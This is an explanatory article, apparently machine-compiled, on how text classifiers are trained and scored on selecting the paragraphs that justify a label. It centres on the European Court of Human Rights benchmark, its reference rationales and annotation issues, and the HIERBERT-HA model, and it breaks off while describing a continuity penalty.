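# Paragraph-level rationale extraction: how classifiers are tested on picking out the paragraphs that justify a label

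## What the task asks a classifier to do

Paragraph-level rationale extraction is a natural language processing task in which a program reads a long document, gives it one or more labels, and picks out the paragraphs that justify them. Researchers then compare its selection with one made by people. The main benchmark, a shared dataset with an agreed way of scoring, consists of cases from the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR), which hears complaints against European states under the European Convention on Human Rights.

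An invented case, much shorter than most real ones, shows what goes in and what should come out:

1. The applicant was born in 1979 and works as an electrician.
2. On the evening of 4 March 2012 police officers arrested him on suspicion of theft.
3. The custody record from his arrival at the station notes no injuries.
4. An officer telephoned his wife to tell her where he was.
5. The applicant states that two officers beat him with truncheons during questioning that night.
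6. On his release the next morning a hospital doctor recorded two broken ribs and bruising across his back.
7. On 9 March he engaged a lawyer, who asked for a copy of the police file.
8. On 20 March he lodged a complaint with the public prosecutor.
9. In April the prosecutor closed the complaint without questioning either officer.
10. In June the district court convicted him of theft and fined him.
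11. In September the regional court dismissed his appeal against the conviction.
12. In January 2013 he spent four days in hospital with appendicitis.

The label is Article 3 of the Convention, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. A lawyer looking for the paragraphs that support a complaint under that article would mark 3, 5, 6 and 9. Paragraph 5 contains the accusation, and paragraph 6 describes the injuries. Paragraph 3 shows that the applicant was unhurt at the station, so the injuries in paragraph 6 must date from his time in custody, though the paragraph itself reads like routine paperwork. Paragraph 9 counts because the Court reads Article 3 as also requiring states to investigate credible complaints of ill-treatment. The remaining eight paragraphs cover background, procedure and an unrelated case of appendicitis.

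The input is the list of twelve paragraphs, and the output is the label "Article 3" and the selection {3, 5, 6, 9}. The selected paragraphs form the rationale. The lawyer's set is the reference rationale, against which researchers score the program's set. They also call it a gold rationale because a person marked it. The program usually represents its selection as a mask, a list with one keep-or-drop decision for each paragraph, here 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0. The eight dropped paragraphs are the complement. The share of paragraphs that the mask keeps, here a third, is called sparsity, which is a little confusing because a higher figure means a longer rationale.

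The example follows the task that Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) set for the ECtHR cases in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*. Their models receive the numbered facts of a case and predict which of 40 articles the applicant claims the state has violated. Chalkidis and colleagues preferred to use the accusation as the label, rather than the verdict, because a reader can usually infer the accusation from the facts alone, whereas the verdict depends heavily on earlier case law that the facts do not contain. This choice also makes the work more manageable for the lawyer marking the paragraphs, who has to decide which facts would prompt a complaint under Article 3 but not whether the complaint ought to succeed.

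### Labels and units

Document classification means assigning a text to one or more categories from a fixed list. The simplest version has two categories and assigns each text exactly one, as when a program sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The ECtHR task is multi-label, so a case can be labeled with any number of the 40 articles, and the average is a little under two.

Rationales are more complicated when a document has several labels. In *K.I. v. Russia*, a real case from the benchmark, Russian authorities in Moscow held an applicant whom Tajikistan wanted on extremism charges. The allegations fall under Article 3 and Article 5, the right to liberty. Paragraphs reporting that courts kept extending the detention bear on Article 5, while those reporting that courts dismissed the risk of ill-treatment in Tajikistan bear on Article 3. The model of Chalkidis and colleagues makes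 a single selection for the whole case, so the mask does not show which paragraph goes with which article. The selection can leave one of the labels unsupported even if every paragraph in it is relevant.

A rationale can consist of single words, short runs of words (spans, or snippets), whole sentences or paragraphs. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of human explanations and found that the unit depends on the task and that most dataset builders let annotators highlight whatever they liked. Paragraphs were the coarsest unit they found, and were rare. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, a later survey limited mainly to the classification of single texts, list some forty datasets, of which only the ECtHR one uses paragraphs. They add that few studies have examined which unit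 suits which purpose, so researchers mostly justify their choice of unit by argument rather than measurement.

The argument for selecting paragraphs rather than words is fairly good for court cases. In a film review, the word "enchanting" is enough to show the reviewer's opinion. In a judgment, the word "beaten" is close to useless without who, when and where, which the paragraph supplies. Chalkidis and colleagues point out that the facts of an ECtHR case are self-contained, run in chronological order and present information in portions that suit legal reasoning. A good selection can therefore have gaps. Paragraphs 3, 5, 6 and 9 of the invented case make sense without 4, 7 and 8, whereas methods that select words usually need some pressure towards neighbouring words to avoid returning scattered ones. Judges also already refer to the facts by paragraph number, and the benchmark's builders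 made use of this.

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), a legal expert extracted the supporting text from ten ECtHR cases, selecting whole key paragraphs or long unbroken passages. Two automatic methods that worked on smaller pieces of the same cases often returned fragments such as "stated that, based". One expert and ten cases are limited evidence, but the expert's selections fit the way lawyers cite.

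Paragraphs are a coarse unit of evidence. In a long paragraph, only one sentence in six may support the label, but a program that selects the paragraph gets full credit whichever sentence it relied on. Even the short paragraph 6 above contains both "two broken ribs" and "hospital". Only the first is a reason to suspect ill-treatment, and the mask doesn't show which one the program relied on.

### Evidence for the label and the workings of the model

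Suppose a program returns "Article 3" together with paragraphs 3, 5, 6 and 9. The program may not have used those paragraphs to reach the label. A selection of text can show either the evidence for a label or the text the model used to choose it. The evidence depends only on the case and the law, whereas two programs that give the same label to the same case may have used different text.

Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020) make this distinction between evidence and explanations in *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction*. Evidence is information that lets a user quickly verify a prediction. It depends on the task rather than the model, so researchers can ask people to mark it and score a program against their marks. An explanation is supposed to give the reasons behind a model's prediction, and no true explanation exists in advance to compare it with. In their example, "A horror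 movie that lacks cohesion," a classifier may well rely on the word "horror", since horror films tend to get lower ratings than other films, but no expert would offer that word as grounds for calling the review negative.

Their own system is a tool for finding evidence. It labels a review and then, using examples that people have marked, tags the words that support that label. If given the opposite label, it tags support for that one too. This helps users see the evidence for each side of a mixed review, and it shows that evidence supports a particular label, whether or not the classifier chose it.

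The invented case can illustrate this gap. Suppose a classifier has learned from its training data that hospitals occur often in Article 3 complaints, and it labels this case correctly mainly because of paragraphs 6 and 12. If it gives 3, 5, 6 and 9 as its rationale, it matches the lawyer's selection perfectly but misleads anyone who reads the rationale as an explanation of how it chose the label. If it gives 6 and 12, the explanation is accurate, but the appendicitis is worthless as evidence and the score is poor. Chalkidis and colleagues report a similar problem with their models, which misused references to health problems and medical examinations as support for Article 3.

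The two qualities at stake are usually called plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An interpretation can have either quality without the other. They give the example of an add-on component trained on human explanations to justify whatever a classifier outputs. Its text will tend to sound right, but it need not reflect how the classifier reached its output.

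Jacovi and Goldberg separate plausibility from faithfulness because of how people use rationales. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with its stated grounds, and who believes that these grounds produced the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful rationale may then be the worst possible outcome, since the judge would at least distrust an obviously silly one. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement. People cannot tell by looking whether a rationale reflects the model, since if they already understood the model they would not need the rationale. For the same reason, nobody can write down the correct answers in advance, so agreement with the paragraphs a lawyer marked can only count towards plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, and they ask for faithfulness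 to be measured by degree rather than as a yes or no.

Agreement with a reference is an indirect measure even of plausibility. The lawyer who marked the ECtHR cases remarked that part of a gold rationale could often justify the allegation by itself. In the invented case, many readers would accept the label from paragraphs 5 and 6 alone, but a program that selected only those two would have found half of the reference. Finding out whether people are convinced by a selection requires showing it to them, which Chalkidis and colleagues say they lacked the resources to do.

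The difference between the evidence for a label and what led a program to assign it is clearest when the label is wrong. If a program assigns the invented case to Article 10, freedom of expression, a lawyer has no evidence to mark, because none of the twelve paragraphs supports that label. Some feature of the text still led the program to assign it, and a developer trying to repair the program would want to know which.

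Benchmarks often conflate the reasons behind a model's decision with the reasons a person would give for it. The ECtHR task requires the model to identify the facts that "most prominently support its decision", which sounds like a request for the model's own grounds. But the gold rationales are the facts that a lawyer marked as clearly indicating an allegation, without reference to any model. Chalkidis and colleagues say they aim for the kind of justification people give, and they measure faithfulness separately. Still, the wording could lead a reader to treat a high agreement score as evidence of how the model reached its decision. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes much the same complaint about large language models, arguing that a model that produces a plausible rationale should be credited with generating rationales, not with explaining a decision.

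Three kinds of method produce rationales. A select-then-predict model has a selector that chooses paragraphs and a predictor that assigns the label from those paragraphs alone. A post-hoc method estimates how much each piece of the text mattered to a trained classifier's output, for instance by altering the text many times and measuring how the output changes. The newest approach is to ask a language model for a label and then for the parts of the input that support it. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) did this with film reviews and with news articles about forced labour.

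Only the select-then-predict design controls what text the predictor receives, and many researchers call its rationales faithful for that reason. Even there, the word "rationale" may be too strong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, prefer "highlight" because "rationale" implies a human-like intention that the model may not have. "Rationale" remains the usual term, and here it means only the text that a person or model selects as justification for a label.

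### Where the task came from

In this field, "rationale" first referred to a person's reasons for a label. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had annotators highlight the phrases in film reviews that showed why someone should see or avoid the film. They then trained a classifier to be less sure of its label when a highlighted phrase was removed, which raised its accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. The rationales were used only for training, and the classifier did not have to produce any. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) made the rationale an output. Its model learned from labels alone to pick out a few words that would suffice for the prediction, such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" for the rating of a beer's appearance, and human annotations were used only to test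 the result. By the end of the decade, many groups were working on variants of this task with different data and scores. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) introduced a common benchmark of seven datasets, from film reviews to reports of clinical trials, and proposed separate measures for agreement with people and for faithfulness. Its rationales are words, spans or sentences. In 2021, Chalkidis and colleagues extended the task to whole paragraphs and to many labels at once. They used about 11,000 ECtHR cases, with reference rationales drawn from the judges' cross-references to the facts and a lawyer's annotations for 50 of the cases.

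## How the reference rationales are made

A judgment of the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) sets out the facts in numbered paragraphs and gives the judges' legal reasoning in a separate part. In the benchmark built by Chalkidis and colleagues, the model reads only the facts. To make the silver rationales, a program extracted the numbers of the fact paragraphs that the judges cite in their reasoning. A lawyer chose the paragraphs that make up the gold rationales.

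### The cases and their labels

The test set is the 1,000 most recent cases in the benchmark, which the Court decided between October 2017 and July 2019. Of the older cases, about 9,000 are for training and 1,000 for choosing a model's settings. Because the cases are split by date, the test cases are all later than the ones a model learned from, as new cases would be in practice. A case has 25 paragraphs of facts on average, with a range of 5 to 259.

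The 40 possible labels leave out the Convention's procedural provisions, such as the rules for electing judges. Most of the 40 are rare. In about 88% of cases, the allegations concern nine articles. Article 6, the right to a fair trial, appears in 394 of the 1,000 test cases. The training data contain more than 5,400 cases on Article 6 but 162 on Article 11, freedom of assembly.

Because the labels are allegations, a case keeps the label "Article 3" even if the Court found no violation of that article. The dataset also includes the Court's rulings, but Chalkidis and colleagues did not use them in their rationale experiments.

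Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Dissonance to Insights* that the Court's registry drafts the facts after the applicant and the government have exchanged arguments, and that it trims the applicant's original account. Chalkidis and colleagues suggest that applicants could use a model like theirs to work out which articles to invoke. An applicant's own account would probably contain more irrelevant detail than the registry's, so the benchmark may make this task look easier than it is.

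### Silver rationales

Chalkidis and colleagues found the silver rationales with regular expressions, which are patterns that match set forms of text such as "See paragraphs 2 and 4." Wherever the judges' reasoning contained such a reference, the program added the cited paragraphs to the rationale. This assumes that judges cite the facts that matter to the allegations. The method takes almost no work per case, so every case in the benchmark has a silver rationale. On average, the rationale covers 24% of the paragraphs in a training case and 31% in a test case.

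Suppose that in the invented case of the police beating, the Court writes that the custody record noted no injuries (see paragraph 3), that a doctor found two broken ribs the next morning (see paragraph 6), and that the applicant complained to a prosecutor who closed the file (see paragraphs 8 and 9). The silver rationale is {3, 6, 8, 9}, while the lawyer's was {3, 5, 6, 9}. The silver rationale lacks paragraph 5, the accusation, because the judges restated it without a reference. It includes paragraph 8 only because they mentioned when he complained.

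The real silver rationales have both faults. They usually contain fewer paragraphs than the lawyer's gold rationales. In the 50 cases that have both kinds, silver covers 31% of the text and gold covers 36%. The silver rationales also contain paragraphs that the lawyer left out. He explained that these paragraphs, such as one stating that the national court did not accept the applicant's claims, are there for technical reasons and do not support an allegation. Part of the mismatch probably arises because the references come from a ruling, while the label is an allegation. Judges have to deal with the government's defence and with what the domestic courts did, and many of the facts they cite in doing so would not prompt anyone to complain.

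Chalkidis and colleagues still conclude that silver rationales may be good enough for ranking competing systems on the full dataset. When they ranked five versions of their model by mean R-precision, their main measure of overlap, the order was the same with either reference. This is weak evidence because the five models are closely related and the differences between their scores were mostly smaller than the variation between training runs.

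### Gold rationales

Chalkidis and colleagues did not select the 50 cases with gold rationales at random from the test set. Each case had to have between 15 and 35 paragraphs, and together the cases had to represent the defendant states as well as possible. The allegations fall only under Article 2 (the right to life), Article 3, Article 5 and Article 6. They chose these articles because applying them depends more on the facts of a case than applying other articles does, and because their classifier did well on them. The selection excludes all very long cases and Article 8, the right to respect for private life, which appears in 188 test cases. The sample is also somewhat easier than the full test set, on which the models' overlap with silver rationales was usually two to four points lower.

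The lawyer first read all the facts and chose, from the four articles, those that the applicant should have invoked. He then selected the paragraphs that "clearly" indicate an allegation under those articles.

Comparing the articles the lawyer chose in the first step with those alleged gives a human score on the classification task. He reached a micro-F1 of 92.3, and the best model reached 87.6 on the same cases. Micro-F1 pools the decisions on all articles and combines precision (the share of chosen articles that were alleged) and recall (the share of alleged articles that were chosen) into a score out of 100. The lawyer's lead was largest on Article 6, where he scored 95.0 and the model 84.2. On Article 5, the model scored slightly higher, at 88.0 to his 85.7.

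Some of the lawyer's errors may have been sound readings of the facts. In a few cases he chose Article 3 or Article 5 when the applicant had not invoked it. He said that attorneys commonly advise clients to raise only what they can prove, so someone who says he was tortured but has no documents may leave Article 3 out of the application. The lawyer also missed a few allegations under Articles 2 and 6.

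These errors can carry over into the gold rationales, because he marked paragraphs for the articles he had chosen himself. If he chose Article 3 and the applicant did not, the reference for a case labelled only Article 5 can include paragraphs about ill-treatment. A model that leaves those paragraphs out can have the right label but still get a lower rationale score. With a score of 92.3 this cannot have happened often, but in a sample of 50 even a few cases affect the overall result somewhat.

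Xu and colleagues object to this kind of reference because people who disagree with a label they have to justify may give distorted reasons for it, and because a single set of marks for several articles, like the model's single mask, does not show which passages support which article. For their own dataset, RaVE, they told two experts which articles the applicant had invoked, asked them to predict the outcome for each, and had them highlight the relevant words for each article separately. This takes more work per case but is closer to how the Court decides, since it rules on one article at a time.

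### ERASER's seven datasets

DeYoung and colleagues built ERASER from seven existing datasets in which people had marked evidence. They converted the datasets to a common format and had people mark some of the documents again. Lengths in the table are in tokens, which here are words and punctuation marks. The figure in brackets is the average length of one marked passage in the training data.

| Dataset | Task | Average document length | Unit marked | Exhaustive marking |
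|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 | Sentence-length passages (39) | Part of the validation and test data |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | One paragraph-length passage (110) | Part of the test data |
| Movie Reviews | Decide whether a review is positive or negative | 774 | Phrases (8) | All of the test data |
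| FEVER | Decide whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | Sentences (31) | More or less, by default |
| MultiRC | Judge whether an answer to a question about a text is true | 303 | Sentences (22) | More or less, by default |
| CoS-E | Choose one of five answers to a common-sense question | 28 | Words and phrases (7) | More or less, by default |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | Words (2) | More or less, by default |

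Only Evidence Inference and BoolQ have documents of several thousand tokens, long enough that picking out the evidence saves a reader real time. BoolQ also comes closest to paragraph selection. Its original release did not keep the Wikipedia articles, so DeYoung and colleagues searched an archive from December 2018 for the passage that best matched each question's source text, and dropped the question if the match was too loose. Each remaining question has one marked passage, whereas a gold rationale in the ECtHR data covers about nine paragraphs in a case of average length, often with gaps between them. BoolQ therefore tests a rather different task.

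### Enough evidence, or all of it

Annotators can mark just enough evidence to justify the label, or all the evidence there is. Most projects instruct them to mark just enough, or don't specify. Herrewijnen and colleagues quote one project that wanted rationales "short and coherent, yet sufficient for supporting the label", and found very few that explicitly asked for all the evidence.

DeYoung and colleagues hired medical professionals to mark all the evidence in a sample of the clinical trial reports. Each document took 31 minutes and cost about $13. In the validation data, the marked share of the text rose from 1.38% under the original marking to 4.47%. For film reviews, it rose from 7.45% to 19.10%.

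By their counts, the two increases came about differently. In the trial reports, the number of marked passages per question rose from 1.3 to 5, while their length stayed about the same, because the professionals found evidence that the original annotators had left unmarked. In the film reviews, the number of passages rose from about 8 to 12, and their average length rose from 6.6 tokens to 12.8. Some of that increase probably reflects the new annotators' preference for highlighting longer phrases rather than newly found evidence.

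When a reference is not exhaustive, the two usual measures of overlap are hard to interpret. Precision is the share of a program's selected paragraphs that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the program selected. Suppose the lawyer in the invented case had stopped after paragraphs 5 and 6, which are enough for a complaint under Article 3. A program that selects 3, 5, 6 and 9 then has a precision of only 50%, because the paragraphs on the custody record and the failed investigation count as mistakes. A program that selects 5, 6 and an irrelevant paragraph about appendicitis, 12, has a precision of 67%. Both have a recall of 100%, even though the second missed paragraphs 3 and 9, which are half of the evidence.

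For the trial reports, if the original marks lie within the exhaustive ones, a program that found exactly what the medical professionals found would have a precision of about 31% against the original reference. When the reference is exhaustive and the program is built to return only a few passages, it cannot reach full recall, however well it chooses them. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend measures based on precision in that situation.

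The ECtHR benchmark has both gold and silver rationales. Chalkidis and colleagues report that the lawyer who made the gold rationales marked all the relevant facts, although the word "clearly" in his instructions left him some room to skip weak evidence. They describe the silver rationales as incomplete. If a model selects a paragraph that isn't in the reference, the selection is therefore more likely to be a real mistake when the reference is gold.

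Experts told to mark everything still need a rule for repeated facts. In detention cases, the facts often describe one court after another extending custody for the same reasons. Xu and colleagues' guidelines require experts to mark only one mention, typically the first, if a single such event would be enough for the legal assessment. If the number of events is itself decisive, as when a complaint concerns how many times the authorities delayed an investigation, the experts mark every mention. The first rule makes sense for a lawyer but causes a problem in scoring, because a program that selects the third extension of custody instead of the first gets no credit for equally good evidence.

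### Sentences and phrases in other long documents

Clinical coding offers the clearest comparison between marking enough evidence to justify a label and marking all of it. US hospitals assign standard codes to the diagnoses and procedures in patient records, mainly for billing. For *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023), professional coders assigned these codes and highlighted the words in the record that justified each one, linking each highlight to a single code. The highlights average about two tokens, and the records average more than 19,000 tokens for a hospital stay.

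Coders normally stop at the first good evidence for a code and ignore equally good evidence further on. Cheng and colleagues therefore had one team, which codes hospital stays, mark just enough evidence in 302 patients' records, and a second team, which codes individual doctors' fees, mark all the evidence for 52 of those patients. The first team averaged 13 highlights per record and the second averaged 107. This is partly because the second team had longer lists of codes, but it also made more highlights per code, about 3.4 compared with 1.2. When two coders marked the same three records as a trial, much of their initial disagreement came from highlighting the same evidence in different places.

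*The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the sufficient evidence for a code was a subset of the complete evidence, using documents that both teams had coded. It was for only 55 of the 331 codes that the teams had in common. The two teams follow different coding rules, and the test was strict, so highlights that differed by a word may have failed it. Still, the result is a reason not to treat one person's "complete" marking as a full list of the evidence. Beckh and colleagues also found highlights that justify nothing on their own, such as "in the distant past" for a patient who used to smoke.

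The main Indian counterpart to the ECtHR benchmark is the Indian Legal Documents Corpus, which Malik and colleagues published in 2021. It contains 34,816 judgments of the Supreme Court of India from 1947 to April 2020, according to *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024). The label records whether the court granted or dismissed the appeal, so the task is closer to predicting a ruling than to recognising an allegation. For 56 of the cases, legal experts marked the sentences that explain the decision. *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* (2023) notes that they also ranked their explanations by importance to the judgment. This ranking, which the ECtHR rationales lack, allows a scorer to penalise an incomplete selection more for missing a central sentence than for missing a marginal one.

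The Indian experts differed in how much text they selected. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that Malik and colleagues could sort them into those who used "holistic reasoning" and those who used "bare-minimum reasoning". A model that returns long rationales will agree better with the holistic group, regardless of how well it chooses them.

A larger Indian collection, PredEx, followed in 2024. *Legal Judgment Reimagined* (2024) calls it the largest set of Indian cases annotated by legal experts, and its test set alone has 3,044 cases from the Supreme Court and several high courts. Recent systems still rely on these datasets. *Vichara* (2026), a system for predicting and explaining Indian appeals, is evaluated on PredEx and the 56 cases from 2021. *Code Like Humans* (2025), a system for clinical coding, uses MDACE and describes it as still one of the very few public datasets with marked evidence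 for long clinical notes. Such datasets are scarce because the work needs lawyers or professional coders, who can take half an hour on a single document.

### Errors in the labels

A rationale justifies a label, so an error in the label can make the rationale wrong too. Namazov and colleagues found many label errors in ECtHR data, though mostly in a different dataset and for a different kind of label. They checked the cases labelled as non-violations, meaning that the Court found no breach of the Convention. In a dataset that Chalkidis and two co-authors released in 2019, only 1,143 of the 5,263 cases with that label were labelled correctly. In the 2021 benchmark, 1,005 of 1,045 were.

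About 3,800 of the wrong labels in the 2019 data belong to cases that the Court had declared wholly or partly inadmissible. The Court rejects an inadmissible complaint without examining its merits, so the judgment does not show whether the state violated the applicant's rights. In other cases, the Court found a violation, but its conclusion lacked the keywords that the dataset's builders had searched for.

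These errors have little effect on the rationale task, which uses the allegations as labels, but they do affect anyone who trains a model on the 2019 data to predict rulings. Namazov and colleagues have since built a replacement dataset from judgments up to December 2025, with 15,221 cases in which the Court found a violation and 1,573 in which it did not. Its labels are outcomes, so it does not replace the 2021 benchmark as a source of reference rationales.

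The allegation labels may themselves be incomplete. Xu and colleagues took 50 cases from HUDOC, the Court's public database, and their experts noticed that in about a quarter of them, the database's list of allegations was missing some articles discussed in the judgment. The experts believe that HUDOC records the main allegation and omits subsidiary ones. Xu and colleagues corrected their sample by checking the text of the judgments, and they warn that other datasets built from the raw database may have the same gaps.

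If the 2021 benchmark omits subsidiary allegations that applicants made, a model and the lawyer who marked the gold rationales would both lose marks for correctly recognising one. The lawyer attributed his extra articles to cautious attorneys, but allegations missing from the database would have had the same effect on his score.

Some codes in clinical records also lack support in the text. When Cheng and colleagues had their own coders recode the hospital stays, the coders confirmed only 45% of the original codes. More than a third of the stays were missing operation notes, so the coders had no evidence for many procedures. Coding rules had also changed over the years. Cheng and colleagues attached evidence only to codes their coders had verified, which keeps unsupported codes out of the reference.

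### Who marks the text, and with what instructions

People who mark the same text for the same label can produce quite different rationales, depending on how researchers recruit and instruct them. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) tested both effects on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. They asked workers to mark the words that support the given label in 100 questions from CoS-E and 100 short film-review sentences.

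Researchers who recruit workers on Mechanical Turk often set a minimum approval rate, which is the share of a worker's past tasks that clients have approved. When Chiang and Lee recruited workers with a rate above 80%, about 17% of the answers on CoS-E had no words marked, although the instructions warned that such answers would be rejected. With a minimum of 95%, the share fell to 1.7%. Careless work remained at every approval level, with some workers marking only the first word of each text and others marking words at random. Even the website's "Master" qualification did not exclude these workers, so Chiang and Lee set ten trial tasks and picked reliable workers by hand.

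They then gave the selected workers seven versions of the instructions. On the film reviews, the share of words marked ranged from 21% to 45%. The lowest figure came from the most precise version, which told workers to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident of the reviewer's opinion. The highest came from a version with sample annotations that highlighted whole phrases. Precise instructions also made workers agree more with one another, while sample annotations did not.

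The choice of instructions even changed which explanation method looked best. Chiang and Lee used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, to compare the workers' marks with the words picked out by several post-hoc methods. The model and its explanations were the same for both sets of instructions. Integrated Gradients agreed best with the marks from the precise instructions, scoring 0.47, ahead of a simpler gradient method at 0.42. With the marks from the whole-phrase examples, it fell to 0.34, behind the simpler method at 0.41.

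The annotators in this experiment were crowd workers marking single words in short texts, and several of the patterns in agreement did not hold for the CoS-E questions, so the experiment cannot show how much a change of wording would affect a lawyer who marks whole paragraphs. But the ECtHR instructions also depend on a vague word, since they ask for the paragraphs that "clearly" indicate an allegation. A lawyer told to mark every paragraph that bears on an allegation would probably mark more than 36% of the text, and models that select more paragraphs would then match the reference better.

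It is often hard to find out what annotators were told. DeYoung and colleagues had people re-annotate three of the ERASER datasets. They report who the annotators were and what they were paid, but Chiang and Lee could not find the detailed instructions. For the other four datasets, the original papers give the instructions but not the annotators' qualifications or pay.

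## How a classifier is trained to select paragraphs

The 2021 ECtHR model, which Chalkidis and colleagues call HIERBERT-HA, learns to select paragraphs without any examples marked by a lawyer or judge. In training it receives the facts of each case and the articles allegedly violated, and a set of penalties pushes it towards selections that are short but contain the evidence. "HIERBERT" stands for a hierarchical version of BERT, a widely used neural network that turns text into lists of numbers. "HA" stands for hard attention, meaning the model keeps or drops each paragraph instead of giving it a weight.

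### One case through the model

The invented case of the police beating has twelve paragraphs. A small version of BERT, already trained on legal text, first converts each one separately into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. At this stage the vector for paragraph 3, the custody record with no injuries, contains nothing about the beating. Two further layers then update each vector with information from the other eleven paragraphs. This helps because paragraph 3 matters only in combination with paragraphs 5 and 6, so a selector that scored it alone would probably drop it. The drawback is that the vector of a kept paragraph may also contain information from dropped ones.

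The model next passes each vector through two separate layers, which produce one version for the selector and one for the predictor. The selector turns its version into a score between 0 and 1 and keeps every paragraph that scores above 0.5. Suppose paragraphs 3, 5, 6, 9 and 12 score 0.55, 0.94, 0.97, 0.48 and 0.61, and the others score close to 0. The mask is then 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 1. The selector narrowly misses paragraph 9, which describes the failed investigation, and keeps paragraph 12, which mentions the appendicitis.

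The mask multiplies the predictor's paragraph vectors, turning those of dropped paragraphs into zeros. The model then combines the vectors by max-pooling, which takes the largest value at each position. For example, if the vectors had only three numbers, pooling (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.8, 0.1) from two kept paragraphs would give (0.9, 0.8, 0.2). The pooled vector has the same length however many paragraphs the model keeps. A final layer turns it into 40 separate probabilities, one for each article.

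Earlier models usually used separate encoders for the selector and the predictor. When Chalkidis and colleagues tried this, the model had 82.8 million parameters, compared with 41.9 million when the two shared an encoder. Both versions classified about equally well on the development data, the cases set aside for choosing a model's settings, but the shared version agreed better with the silver rationales. Removing the two separate layers after the shared encoder reduced this agreement.

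Memory limits how much of a case the model can read. On a graphics card with 32 GB of memory, HIERBERT-HA could take up to 50 paragraphs of 256 words each, which is enough for an average case but not for the longest ones. In *MIL-BERT*, Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh (2026) avoid this limit in a model that selects excerpts, typically of 256 tokens. The model first finds the highest-scoring excerpts in a document without storing the intermediate results that training requires. It then processes only those excerpts again, this time storing those results. The memory needed therefore depends on the number of selected excerpts, not on the length of the document. The longest document in their experiments had about 880,000 tokens.

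In most of those experiments, MIL-BERT selects one excerpt for each possible label, so a reader can see which excerpt goes with which label. HIERBERT-HA's single mask doesn't show this. However, MIL-BERT's one excerpt per label cannot cover the roughly nine paragraphs that a lawyer would mark in an average ECtHR case.

### Training through a threshold

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. HIERBERT-HA's main loss is cross-entropy. It adds −ln(p) for each article the applicant alleged and −ln(1 − p) for each article the applicant did not allege, where p is the article's predicted probability. For an alleged article, a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a probability of 0.3 adds 1.20. Each training step computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter changed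 slightly, and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

The 0.5 threshold interferes with this. Paragraph 9 has a score of 0.48. Raising the score to 0.49 doesn't change the output, because the model still drops the paragraph. The gradient is therefore zero, so training doesn't raise the score even if keeping paragraph 9 would greatly improve the prediction.

HIERBERT-HA applies the threshold when it makes a prediction but skips it when it computes gradients, treating each mask value as the score itself. If including slightly more of paragraph 9 would lower the loss, training raises that paragraph's score, which may eventually pass 0.5. This is an approximation, since the predictor receives only whole paragraphs. Lei and colleagues had instead used reinforcement learning, sampling selections at random and making those that led to a low loss more likely. That approach tends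 to be slower and less stable.

Many later models combine random sampling with the bypass. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) describes a version in which the selector adds random noise to its scores so that it tries different selections during training. A setting called the temperature controls how sharply the noisy scores separate into keep and drop. It starts at 5, which keeps the scores soft and the gradients steady. It then falls to 0.1, which pushes the scores close to 0 or 1, so they better approximate a choice to keep or drop.

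Even with usable gradients, training can go wrong because the selector and predictor depend on each other. The selector learns which paragraphs are useful from the predictor's loss, but the predictor learns only from the paragraphs the selector passes on. If the selector starts by choosing poor paragraphs, the predictor may adapt to them, so that its loss trains the selector to keep choosing them.

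### Penalties on the selection

Cross-entropy alone does little to make the model drop paragraphs. Without further penalties, HIERBERT-HA kept 90% of the paragraphs in the development data. Chalkidis and colleagues therefore added penalties to the loss, each multiplied by a tuned weight. In the formulas below, n is the number of paragraphs, and zᵢ is 1 if the model keeps paragraph i and 0 otherwise.

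The sparsity penalty controls the length of the selection:

sparsity penalty = | T − (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n |

T is the target share, which Chalkidis and colleagues set at 0.3 because silver rationales cover about 30% of a case. If the model keeps four of the twelve paragraphs in the invented case, the penalty is |0.3 − 0.333|, or about 0.03. The penalty is 0.7 if it keeps all twelve and about 0.22 if it keeps only one. The target is the same for every case, although some cases surely need a larger share of their paragraphs than others.

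Lei and colleagues also penalized gaps, because scattered single words make a poor rationale. The continuity penalty is the number of switches between keeping and dropping, divided by the number of places where a switch could occur:

continuity penalty = ( |z₂ − z₁| + |z₃ − z₂| + … + |zₙ − zₙ₋₁| ) / (n − 1)

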